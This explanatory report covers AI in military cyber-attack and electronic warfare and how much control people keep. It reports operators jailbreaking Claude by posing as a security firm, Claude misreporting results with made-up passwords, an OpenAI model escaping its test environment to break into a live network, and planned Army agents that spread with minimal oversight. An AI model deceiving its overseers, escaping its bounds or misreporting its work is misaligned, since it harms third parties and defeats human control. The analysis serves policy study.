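# AI in offensive cyber and electronic warfare, and how armed forces square it with human control

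## Cyber-attack, electronic warfare and the ways a person can control them

Modern armed forces depend on computer networks and radio signals, and they attack those of their opponents. An offensive cyber operation uses computer networks to disrupt or damage an opponent's systems, or to deny access to them. Electronic warfare is the military use of the radio spectrum to sense, jam or deceive an opponent, and to protect one's own signals. Armed forces are adding artificial intelligence to both, largely because attack and defence can happen faster than a person can follow. Many of these forces say people still control the critical decisions. How much control people have depends on which decisions the forces count as critical, and on whether a person makes each one in advance, makes it at the time, or only watches the system make it.

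### Offensive cyber operations

Spies and saboteurs both have to get into an opponent's network and stay there unnoticed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), the main public text of US military doctrine on the subject, distinguishes the two by effect. "Exploitation" covers gaining and keeping access, mapping the network, collecting information, finding weaknesses and putting tools in place for later. "Attack" begins once the operation deprives users of some function of the system. Attackers can degrade a system by a stated percentage, disrupt it completely for a set period, or destroy it beyond repair. They can also manipulate its data so that the network appears to work normally until something physical goes wrong. Spies usually need to stay hidden, but the victim of an attack eventually notices that equipment has stopped working.

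Exploitation and attack need the same access, so a defender who finds an intruder often cannot tell what the intruder came for. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell their planners to call what opponents do "malicious cyberspace activity", because the opponent's purpose may be unknown. They also use "offensive cyberspace operation" for missions that can include exploitation as well as attack. These definitions date from 2018. The Pentagon published a revised edition in December 2022, but according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023), only holders of Defense Department access cards can read it.

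Attack is harder than espionage in one respect. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commander needs an attack to work predictably, at the right moment in a larger operation, and preferably more than once. The intruders who took personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach dated to 2015, had to succeed only once, at any time. By contrast, during the American operation in Venezuela, Caracas briefly lost power just as US forces were moving in, though special operations troops still did the decisive work. Russia's opening cyberattacks on Ukraine in 2022 were limited in scale, and the Ukrainians recovered quickly.

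Bahrami and colleagues attribute this modest record to human limits, such as how fast analysts can develop targets and how many campaigns one team can sustain, and they expect AI to lift those limits. Two of the five authors work for Dreadnode, an offensive AI company, so the forecast deserves some caution, but the limits they describe do explain why armed forces want the technology.

### Electronic warfare

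The Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Airborne Electronic Attack Programs* describes three branches of electronic warfare. In electronic support, crews detect and locate an opponent's radar and radio transmissions and work out how to avoid, jam or deceive them. Electronic protection limits the signals one's own equipment gives off and hardens it against interference. Electronic attack jams or deceives enemy radars, radios and data links. The engineers' institute IEEE also places high-power microwave weapons under electronic attack in its overview *Electronic Warfare*.

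Jamming drowns out a signal. Brookings' *AI in the aether* notes that a roadside bomb may be triggered by a signal from something as ordinary as a garage-door opener. A transmitter on a passing vehicle can fill that frequency with noise so that the signal never reaches the bomb. Deception supplies a false signal. An attacker can broadcast false satellite-navigation data, for example, so that a ship's receiver plots the wrong position. The navigator may sail on, whereas a blank screen would have alerted them that something was wrong.

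Cyber-attack and electronic warfare overlap because a modern radar or radio is largely software. The Pentagon's definition of cyberspace, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), includes telecommunications networks and embedded processors as well as the internet. An attacker might therefore blind an air-defence radar by transmitting at its antenna or by tampering with the computer behind it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include spoofing an adversary's sensors, a familiar electronic warfare technique, among the things a cyber-attack may do.

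Because of this overlap, the UK Ministry of Defence announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command in May 2025 to bring cyber and electronic warfare together. The new command sets priorities and coordinates, but Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025) explains that it does not carry out offensive cyber operations. Those are carried out by the National Cyber Force, which the ministry has run jointly with the signals intelligence agency GCHQ since 2020.

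### Scripts, learned models and agents

Three different technologies are called AI or autonomy in these systems. The simplest is the script, which consists of fixed rules that a programmer wrote beforehand. In Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), the legal scholar Tim McFarland gives the example of a hypothetical cyber weapon that carries a description of a certain type of database, damages any system that matches it, and otherwise keeps searching. The developers chose the targets when they wrote the description, although the weapon may appear to choose them itself.

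In machine learning, developers run a learning algorithm over example data to produce a model that does the job in place of written rules. The model may classify, such as by identifying whether a signal comes from an air-defence radar or an airliner, or optimise, such as by selecting the most effective jamming setting available. Many models finish learning before anyone uses them. Some keep learning in operation, and McFarland notes that the rules in force at a given moment may then be rules that no person wrote.

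An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal through many steps of its own choosing. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) compares agents with the older tools of penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems. An engineer can list everything that an older tool can do, but not everything that an agent can do, because an agent's actions come from a model whose outputs vary and are hard to explain both before and after the event. This makes it harder to review an agent for safety in advance and to establish afterwards who was responsible for what. Happe and colleagues also report that, in July 2026, researchers documented the first ransomware operation that a language model had carried out from start to finish.

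Writers disagree about where automation ends and autonomy begins. Vignard draws the line at machine learning in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to AI security tools, draws it at the ability to adapt to situations that nobody programmed, and borrows a six-level scale from self-driving cars, from no tools at all to full autonomy. McFarland rejects any sharp line and treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so that even a thermostat has a little.

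McFarland's view is more useful for questions of human control, because a machine can act alone without learning anything. The Israeli Harpy drone, which is decades old, circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library, and attacks the source of a match with no person involved. Conventional software is enough for that, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Marketing can also overstate a system's autonomy. The company behind XBOW, a commercial hacking agent, advertised it as needing "no human input", but people were checking its findings for mistakes, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025).

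### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control come from the debate about armed robots. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each specified action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one is in a position to approve or stop it in time.

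Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out a version of these three terms and warned that a weapon under very limited supervision is effectively out of the loop, even if a person is formally supervising it. That is a sensible test, and electronic and cyber systems fail it easily. Vignard observed in 2017 that automated network defences were already responding too fast for anyone to watch in real time. In electronic warfare, Brookings warns, an opponent's jamming can stop people from controlling unmanned weapons at a distance, which gives designers a reason to build weapons that need no connection.

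Human approval can also provide little control. Happe and colleagues point out that someone who approves a task for an AI tool may never see the many steps that follow. They add that approval guards only against accidents, since an operator who intends harm will approve the harmful action.

In their introduction, Liivoja and Väljataga take seriously the worry that if an autonomous system is meant to be fast, a person who second-guesses every step defeats its purpose. This is a strong argument against having a person check each step of an operation already under way. It is much weaker against human choice of the target, which planners may have spent months preparing. Whether there is a human in the loop therefore has to be asked about each decision separately, since the answer can vary within a single weapon.

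### Five decisions

A cyber or electronic operation has at least five points at which a commander can place a person.

1. Choosing the aim and target: which system to affect, how severely and for how long. US doctrine requires a military order for an offensive cyber operation, and planners normally specify when a disruption should start and stop.
2. Choosing the tool: which software to use, or which form of jamming or deception.
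3. Releasing it: giving the word for the software to run or the jammer to transmit.
4. Approving changes of method during the operation. The opponent repairs a weakness, or a radar hops to another frequency, and the attack has to continue differently or fail.
5. Ending it, because the aim is met, the time is up or the effects have reached something they should not.

A person can settle most of these decisions ahead of time. McFarland describes autonomy as control that people apply "in advance rather than in real time", which fits the choice of target or a fixed stopping time well. Changes of method are harder to settle this way, because a commander can set limits on them beforehand but cannot assess a particular change that nobody has thought of yet.

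People chose Stuxnet's target, built the worm for it and released it, but took no part in the stage that followed. The worm came to light in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Much about its use is still unknown, but researchers at the security company Symantec worked out a likely course of events, which McFarland summarises. The attackers would have needed the design documents of the plant's control systems and a replica of the equipment on which to test their code. The work may have taken five to ten core developers six months. Somebody then had to bring the worm into the plant, perhaps a contractor who did not know they were carrying it.

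From then on the worm followed its built-in instructions, and nobody had to approve what it did next. Its makers could not count on an internet connection in the plant, so they wrote it to work without one. *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware* (Lemos, 2012) reported that they had also put a date in the code, 24 June 2012, that stopped the worm from copying itself through USB sticks. By then the worm had been publicly known for about two years. A stopping date limits how long a weapon spreads, but it stays fixed whatever happens in the meantime.

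Suppose an air force sends aircraft through airspace that enemy radar covers. Jamming the radar can protect them, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Planners choose the route and decide which radars to suppress. Specialists choose and load the jamming techniques, and the crew switches the jammer on. Then the radar changes its signal. If the jammer waits for someone on board to approve a response, the radar may find the aircraft first. This is why, as Brookings reports, designers have partly or fully automated many such measures and countermeasures. The crew is still on the loop, since it can turn the jammer off, but it is not in the loop when the jammer changes technique.

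How much that gap matters depends on whether the jammer uses a fixed library of responses or learns in flight. Engineers have considered every response in a fixed library before the flight, but if the jammer learns, they have approved only its method of finding responses. McFarland would still call the result the operator's intent, because the operator meant the system to learn. That is fair as a description of the operator's purpose, but it doesn't mean anyone considered the particular signal the jammer transmits or who else might be using that frequency.

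## How AI agents carry out cyber-attacks, and what the US military is building

Breaking into a network takes far more decisions than jamming a radar, often over weeks or months. AI agents can now make most of those decisions on practice networks, and an AI model did most of the work in at least one real espionage campaign. The US military's publicly documented programmes are at an earlier stage. They consist of budget requests, pilot projects and one plan for self-directing attack agents, for which the Army picked a bidder in October 2026.

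### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, noticed people using Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and published an unusually detailed account of it that November.

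The operators told Claude that it was helping a security firm with legitimate tests, then split each intrusion into small technical tasks and handed them to copies of the model. Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. They picked the targets and later approved the move from studying a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take.

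The 80 to 90 percent figure is a share of the work and doesn't measure how much control people had. Someone who makes only five decisions may still make the most important ones, if each determines whether a whole stage of the operation goes ahead. Anthropic is the only source for the figures, and it could see only what the operators did through its own service.

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a study by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, treats the campaign as the point when AI went from helping hackers to doing the hacking. But the campaign was still espionage, which US doctrine classes as exploitation. Anthropic described stolen data rather than damaged equipment.

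### From reconnaissance to damage assessment

An operation begins with reconnaissance, finding out what machines the target has, what software they run and who looks after them. In the 2025 campaign, Claude did this against several organisations at once with little supervision. The agent, rather than a human analyst, decides where to look and which leads to follow. But it can only work from what it finds on the network, and defenders can plant decoys there. The US Army has held an exercise with technology companies that explored how to lure and manipulate an opponent's AI agents, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Human hackers fall for decoys too, but a decoy that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others.

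Next the attacker usually needs a flaw in the target's software. Finding one used to be slow work for a small number of specialists. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested whether machines could do it in the Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven computer systems competed with no human help. Each had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, write attacks on its opponents' copies and repair its own. The winner, a system called Mayhem, then entered a contest against teams of people and came last. The programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge ran on a stripped-down operating system that DARPA had made for the contest, so the machines did not have to handle ordinary software.

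DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source software and allowed language models. In the August 2025 final, the competing systems found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152. The contest rewarded repair, but an attacker also has to start by finding a flaw and proving that it can be triggered.

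At this stage AI replaces a specialist's judgement about which program deserves months of attention. It can report flaws that do not exist, which is why people were checking the output of the commercial agent XBOW. Whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for use is a separate decision that has little to do with skill. The US government makes that decision through an interagency review, which depends on flaws turning up slowly enough for officials to discuss them. If an agent finds a flaw during an operation and uses it minutes later, officials have no time to do so.

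Breaking in is usually the first step that the victim has a good chance of noticing. A failed attempt can alert defenders and reveal the flaw, which they may then fix. The operators of the 2025 campaign kept the decision to break in for themselves. When an agent makes that decision, no person checks whether the system belongs to the intended target, or whether there was supposed to be a target at all. According to Booz Allen, in July 2026 an OpenAI model that no one had told to attack anything found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

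An intruder who breaks into a network often lands on the wrong machine and has to collect passwords, gain higher privileges and move from computer to computer to reach the right one. An AI agent takes over the human operator's decisions about which machine to try next and whether the gain is worth the risk of discovery. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a paper from the think tank RAND, reports that one model picked up where a different model had left off, which saved it time and money. The paper warns that this could make it harder to work out who was behind an attack. A military agent might similarly build on a break-in by a criminal or an ally without its commander knowing.

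In Booz Allen's list of stages, an attack typically ends with control of the victim's domain, which lets an intruder manage accounts across the whole network. A spy's operation is nearly over at this point, but a military attacker still has to disable something on schedule. There is little evidence that AI can do this. The AI-run ransomware operation of July 2026 did produce an effect, but a criminal can lock files whenever the agent reaches them.

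A preplanned attack may also fail because the target has changed since the attack was prepared. Bahrami and colleagues quote a 2017 finding by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, that cyber weapons cannot sit in storage "with confidence that they will work when needed". An agent that adapts to the target it finds might solve this problem, which would make it attractive to armed forces. But adapting means changing the method of attack after the commander has approved it.

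The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer describes a "subversive trilemma" in which improving the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation tends to weaken the other two. Bahrami and colleagues cite this trilemma and expect AI to ease it. That is plausible for speed and intensity but less convincing for control, because much of the added speed comes from letting the agent make choices that people used to make.

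The last stage is judging the result, which armed forces call battle damage assessment. This was already difficult before AI. Bahrami and colleagues observe that analysts have no accepted way to compare cyber effects with physical ones, so a six-hour power cut counts as "disruption" while a wrecked substation counts as "damage". AI agents can also misreport their results. During the 2025 campaign, Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A false report of success wastes some of a spy's time, but it may lead an air force to send aircraft towards a radar that is still switched on. The commander therefore needs a second source, such as a satellite image or an intercepted signal, before acting on the agent's report.

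### Tests on practice networks

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how AI agents handle a whole intrusion. Its "cyber ranges" are simulated networks in which experts have arranged machines, services and weaknesses so that an attacker must complete a long chain of steps. In the two older ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the model starts with a foothold inside the network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduced a harder range, Zero Energy, which the institute built after consulting Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way through.

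| Range | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company network) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy (stronger controls, no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | no successes |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
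| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts |

No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, but by 1 December two models could reliably solve a network designed to be much harder. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, with no human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute admitted that the pace of progress had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

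The change in reliability matters more to armed forces than the price. An agent that succeeds in three attempts out of ten is useful to a criminal, who can move on to another victim, but of little use to a commander who needs to disable a particular air-defence network on a particular night. Twelve successes out of twelve is the first of these results to come near the predictability a military planner would want, at least in a simulation.

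Two conditions made the Zero Energy test easier than it might have been. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. Those safeguards are less likely to limit armed forces, which might obtain a model without them or build their own. Thesis9 also reports that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

### What a practice network leaves out

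A defended military network has people watching it. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that the older ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and imposed no penalty on a model for setting off an alarm. After the first results in April, The Decoder noted that they did not establish whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system. Zero Energy's stronger controls partly addressed that objection, but it still had no security team. An agent that makes a hundred noisy attempts in an hour can pass such a test, but on a watched network the first few might end the operation.

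RAND's researchers want future tests to include defenders who respond. *Cybersecurity AI* describes one way to do this, using contests in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time. The results challenge the common assumption that AI favours the attacker. But the contests date from 2025, before the models that solved Zero Energy, so they are better evidence for the testing method than for the current balance between attack and defence.

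Military networks differ from simulated company networks in other ways. Some aren't connected to the internet. Weapons and radars may run on equipment whose manuals have never been public, so a model would have seen little about that equipment in training. Stuxnet's makers apparently needed the plant's design documents and a replica of its equipment, which a model couldn't get by reasoning faster. Simulations are also isolated from other people's systems. If an agent shuts down the wrong server in a simulation, the experimenters reset it, but on a real network that server might belong to a hospital.

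The tests may also understate the danger. Booz Allen argues that evaluating a model by itself misses much of its capability, because the tools and software around it also matter. A state could give an agent stolen passwords, specialised tools and months of intelligence about the target. Tests on practice networks are therefore good evidence that an agent can link the steps of an intrusion without help, but not of how often it would succeed against a military opponent that is trying to catch it.

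### Cyber Command: a large request and scattered pilots

US Cyber Command directs the American military's operations in and through computer networks. For the 2026 fiscal year, it asked Congress for $5 million for a programme called "AI for Cyber Operations", its first dedicated spending on AI. For 2027, it asked for $138 million. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* describes what the command told Congress it would buy.

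For offensive operations, the money would pay for AI to help develop targets, plan missions automatically and work out how the parts of a mission depend on each other. The aim is to prepare targets faster and give commanders more options. For intelligence, AI would sort large datasets and track opponents' activity. Defenders would get faster analysis of malicious software. A fourth category covers foundational work such as training models, checking their reliability and bringing in "agentic AI frameworks". The command also wants language models that can run on networks at several levels of secrecy, and AI task forces throughout its organisation, modelled on one it set up in 2024.

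Most of the offensive items on this list concern preparation for operations. Cyber Command describes adding automation to "manual workflows" to make its operators more efficient, a more limited goal than software that attacks by itself. Faster planning still affects human control. If AI prepares ten target proposals in the time analysts used to need for one, the approving officer has less time for each, unless the command slows down or appoints more officers. The request lists agents under foundations, with no public detail about whether they would attack, defend or do administrative work.

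The planned spending also falls, to $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. Even the $138 million is only about 3.5 percent of the nearly $4 billion that Cyber Command controls through its special budget authority. These figures are requests and forecasts for one named programme, and they exclude classified budgets and any AI that the Army, Navy or Air Force buys separately.

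Cyber Command already uses some AI in operations. General Joshua Rudd, who leads the command and the National Security Agency, told senators in the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that many of the command's pilot projects "are having operational impacts today". He said AI was improving the command's collection, detection, exploitation, manoeuvre, and command and control. His mention of exploitation and manoeuvre suggests that AI helps people get into opponents' networks or move around in them. Rudd did not name any pilot in the statement's section on AI or describe what any had done, so the public cannot tell whether an AI system has taken part in an attack.

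Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports that Rudd gave a House committee that figure, which was a quarter higher than the year before. He did not divide the total into attack and defence or say how many missions involved AI. In his written statement he counted just over two dozen "hunt forward" missions, in which American teams look for intruders on allies' networks at the allies' invitation, but there is no public breakdown of the rest.

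Cyber Command's AI work seems less organised than the budget documents suggest. The Record's *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* quotes an unnamed official complaining that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing". Other anonymous sources wanted the new AI chief, Rear Admiral Ronzelle Green, to bring the projects together. If the command's officials are unsure where its AI work is centred, a senior commander may struggle to track how much autonomy each project has.

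### The Army's plan for 2033

Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of this force, has published a slower timetable. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025) describes a plan that moves in phases from AI that assists soldiers to "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033". Roman was the command's chief of public affairs, so the article is an official, favourable account.

The tools it names are mostly defensive or administrative. Panoptic Junction identifies the most vulnerable parts of a network and directs monitoring tools to watch them. The prototype detected 87 percent of malicious activity, but Roman gives no rate of false alarms, so it is hard to say how useful the tool would be to a busy team. By July 2025 the command had moved it into a 12-month pilot. The tool closest to offence is GhostCrew, which predicts paths of attack and recommends actions to "red teams", the soldiers who test American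 networks by attacking them. A person still decides what to do with the recommendations.

In April 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands Army Cyber Command, told reporters that a level of agentic AI he had expected in 12 to 18 months "has arrived today", according to Axios. Eubank was discussing defence. By October the command's Task Force Lexington had "mapped out" an entire defensive team of agents, as DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). In October the command also chose a bid for a project that would go well beyond defence.

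### ECHOTRIBBLE

ECHOTRIBBLE is Army Cyber Command's project for software that would "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and find and neutralise targets. The command and an innovation centre in Augusta, Georgia, presented it to companies, universities and military units in June 2026 and put the slides online. A public contracting notice followed in July. MadRobot's *The US Army wants AI agents that hack its enemies* (2026) notes that much of the notice's language was defensive.

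Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reported for The Intercept that an internal question-and-answer document for contractors described the project as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. According to the document, neutralising could mean "disabling the threat completely or temporarily" or deleting it from the target. That definition is broad. Deleting a threat could mean removing only an opponent's malicious software, while disabling it completely could mean putting the machine itself out of use.

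The software would behave somewhat like a computer worm. In an example from the June slides, it arrives on a laptop, identifies other devices on the same network and makes copies of itself suited to each. The Army also wants it to work on systems with no outside connection and to remove itself when finished. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command ECHOTRIBBLE AI Agents* (2026), which summarises Biddle's reporting, adds that the agents would communicate with the Army as little as possible to avoid discovery.

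ECHOTRIBBLE is a long way from use. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and five of them presented between 6 and 8 October 2026. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the assessors chose one on the last day, with a contract still to follow. The innovation centre did not name the company. In the slides, a prototype was due around 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. If the work takes that long from the October decision, the prototype would not arrive until spring 2027. MadRobot notes that a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition, so the October choice may also determine who gets that contract.

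It is less clear how much control people would have. The public notice requires the software to "operate with minimal human oversight". Soldiers could set "predefined triggers" that determine what the agents attack and where, and the agents would spread only under conditions fixed in advance. People would therefore still choose the target, or at least describe it, and would presumably release the software, but they would have little say in how the agents changed their methods afterwards. On a network with no outside connection, people could not intervene at all, and the limits set at the start would be their only control.

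The question-and-answer document is the obvious place for a rule on human approval, but the passages Biddle quotes define only the mission and what neutralising means. Bot Mutiny's longer summary mentions no point at which a person must approve an attack. "Minimal" oversight does not mean none, and the Army may have such a rule in classified requirements or in the orders for each operation, but nothing public confirms this. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage.

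Under the notice, companies could build the software on either fixed rules or instructions to a language model, and could run small models on the captured device. An ECHOTRIBBLE built on fixed rules would resemble Stuxnet with better tools, while one directed by a language model would be as hard to review beforehand as any other AI agent. The Army has not published the winning design, so outsiders don't know which kind it chose.

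Experts who spoke to Biddle concentrated on what an agent might do on the way to its target. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asked whether an agent might go through an American water utility where the opponent had hidden equipment, and take the utility down as well. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at RAND, warned that current models lack the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who founded an organisation that campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called a mandate for autonomous systems to neutralise threats "incredibly dangerous". The break-in at Hugging Face makes that concern hard to dismiss.

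Anderson's question has practical consequences for whoever sets the triggers. A list of permitted targets does not protect the water utility, because the utility was never a target. The Army would also need to limit which networks an agent may pass through, and the agent would need to identify whose network it was on, which experienced analysts often find difficult. Pugh, an Army official, has acknowledged that there are "different levels of policy and legal questions around" autonomous agents in cyberspace, DefenseScoop reported.

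## How jammers that learn work

An aircrew may have only seconds to deal with a radar that has started tracking them. Air forces have traditionally prepared by loading each jammer before a flight with a library of enemy signals and a response to each one. Engineers are now trying to build jammers that can work out a response to an unfamiliar signal during the flight, which they call cognitive electronic warfare.

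### Libraries of known signals

For decades a radar's type could be identified from its signal, because the signal depended on the hardware. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) call identifying a radar this way "a memory game" in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force. The aircraft's receiver measures a few properties of each burst, such as its average frequency, the length of its pulses and how often they repeat. It then searches the library for a radar with the same properties, and the match determines which prepared response the jammer uses. Operators once looked up matches by hand in tables, but modern aircraft do it automatically from a "mission data file" that ground staff load before the mission.

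When an enemy signal changes, Air Force staff have to notice the change, work out whether it matters, rewrite the library or the aircraft's software, and load the new version. Vedula and colleagues asked the people who do this work how long each step takes. The best case is an emergency update for a single enemy radar or jammer, and the worst is a low-priority update that has several delays.

| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
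|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analysing the signal | Up to 1 hour | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
| Gathering and studying intelligence on the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Rewriting the library | Within 1 week | 6 months | Never, if the intelligence does not turn up |
| Testing (F-16 fighter) | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Loading the update | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or not at all |

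Emergency updates can skip much of the intelligence work if analysts already have data on the signal from another region. Programmers told the researchers that they sometimes write library entries that trick the aircraft's software into responding correctly until a proper fix is ready.

The Air Force has been trying to speed up electronic warfare updates. Losey (2024), in *US Air Force says it’s on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*, reported that Colonel Josh Koslov, who commanded the wing responsible for much of this work, had once called a three-hour update a "moonshot" but now thought it was within reach. This was only a forecast, and even three hours would be too slow for some radars that American aircraft may face.

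### Radars that change their signal

A library works as long as enemy radars keep to signals already recorded in it. A software-defined radar can generate a new waveform, then switch to another moments later, so an analyst may add a waveform to the library that the radar never uses again. Other radars transmit at such low power, or in such irregular pulses, that ordinary receivers can miss them. Some use signals that look like commercial communications.

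Vedula and colleagues concluded that, against the most advanced of these radars, the Air Force would have to update its equipment within seconds to minutes. No ground team could collect data, analyse it and test a change in that time, so the aircraft would have to do most of this itself.

An adaptive jammer adjusts to the signals it receives, but only within rules that engineers wrote before the flight. A cognitive jammer also retrains itself during the mission. Some writers call both AI, so a jammer that its maker advertises as AI may only be choosing from a fixed list of responses.

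Engineers will still need libraries of recorded signals to train cognitive systems. Vedula and colleagues expect demand for human analysts to grow.

### The learning loop

DARPA set out four tasks for a jammer that could counter unknown radars. It would have to isolate the radar's signal, deduce what threat the radar posed, produce a countermeasure and assess whether the countermeasure had worked. Haigh (2026), in *Cognitive RF Systems*, adds that the system must learn from its own actions. Karen Haigh is an engineer who consults on these systems and co-wrote a textbook about them. Put together, the requirements form a loop:

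1. Sense. The receiver records the radio energy around the aircraft.
2. Separate. Software sorts the overlapping signals by transmitter, whether hostile, friendly or neutral.
3. Classify. The system compares each signal with its library. If nothing matches, it estimates the transmitter's purpose from its behaviour. A radar that suddenly switches on, changes its waveform and keeps its beam on a moving aircraft is probably a threat.
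4. Choose a response.
5. Judge the effect from outside. The jammer cannot see the enemy's screen, so it compares what the radar does next with what it would expect a successfully jammed radar to do.
6. Adjust. The system raises or lowers its estimate of how well that response works, and the loop starts again.

An adaptive jammer can go through the first five steps, but a cognitive one must also complete the sixth. That step is difficult because a jammer gets very few examples to learn from. Haigh warns that a rarely used radar mode "may be lethal before we have multiple observations" of it. Large neural networks usually need many examples, so Haigh recommends, among other methods, training the network before the mission, freezing most of it and retraining only a small final part in flight. This should also make the system easier to control, since testers can examine the frozen part beforehand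 and concentrate on what the remaining part might learn.

### Why the jammer needs to identify the signal

Whether noise jamming works depends on how strong it is compared with the echo that the radar is looking for. When the target itself carries the jammer, the ratio of jamming to signal is

J/S = (PjGj / PtGt) × (4πR² / σ) × (Br / Bj)

- J is the jamming power that gets into the radar's receiver, and S is the power of the echo from the target.
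- Pj is the power that the jammer transmits, and Gj is its antenna gain, a measure of how well the antenna concentrates that power towards the radar.
- Pt and Gt are the radar's own transmitted power and antenna gain.
- R is the distance between the radar and the target.
- σ is the target's radar cross-section, an area that expresses how strongly it reflects the radar's signal.
- Br is the width of the band of frequencies that the radar's receiver accepts, and Bj is the width of the band over which the jammer spreads its power. The formula assumes that Bj is at least as large as Br.

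Long range favours a jammer carried by the target aircraft. The radar's signal spreads out on its way to the aircraft and again on its way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. The jamming travels only one way, so it weakens with the square. The ratio of jamming to echo is therefore proportional to the square of the distance, and it falls as the aircraft gets closer, until the radar can pick out the echo despite the noise.

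The last term shows the value of identifying the signal. Suppose the radar's receiver accepts a band 5 MHz wide. A jammer that has identified that band can put all its power there, and Br/Bj is 5/5, or 1. If it has only narrowed the signal to a 500 MHz range and jams the whole range, Br/Bj is 5/500, or 0.01. The jamming within the radar's band is then 100 times weaker, and making up for this would take 100 times the power, which a small drone cannot supply. Because the ratio depends on R², the same loss also lets the radar detect its target through the jamming from ten times as far away.

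Engineers call the narrow method spot jamming and the wide one barrage jamming. As IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* explains, barrage jamming can cover a radar that hops between frequencies, but it puts less power on each one. It also interferes with anyone else using those 500 MHz. Identifying the signal correctly therefore helps the jammer and protects bystanders.

### Choosing a response by trial and error

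Once the jammer has found the signal, it has to select what to send. Suppose it has eight possible responses, and it is unclear which will work. If it tries each one once and keeps the best, that result may have been luck. If it keeps trying all eight equally, it spends most of its time on poor ones. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. A common solution is to try every option a few times, then favour those that have worked while still occasionally trying the others.

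*Jamming Bandits* (Amuru, Tekin and colleagues, 2014) describes a jammer that has almost no information about the radio link it is attacking. The jammer chooses a type of signal, a power level and the fraction of time it spends transmitting. It scores each choice by how far the link's error rate rises above a target, divided by the power used.

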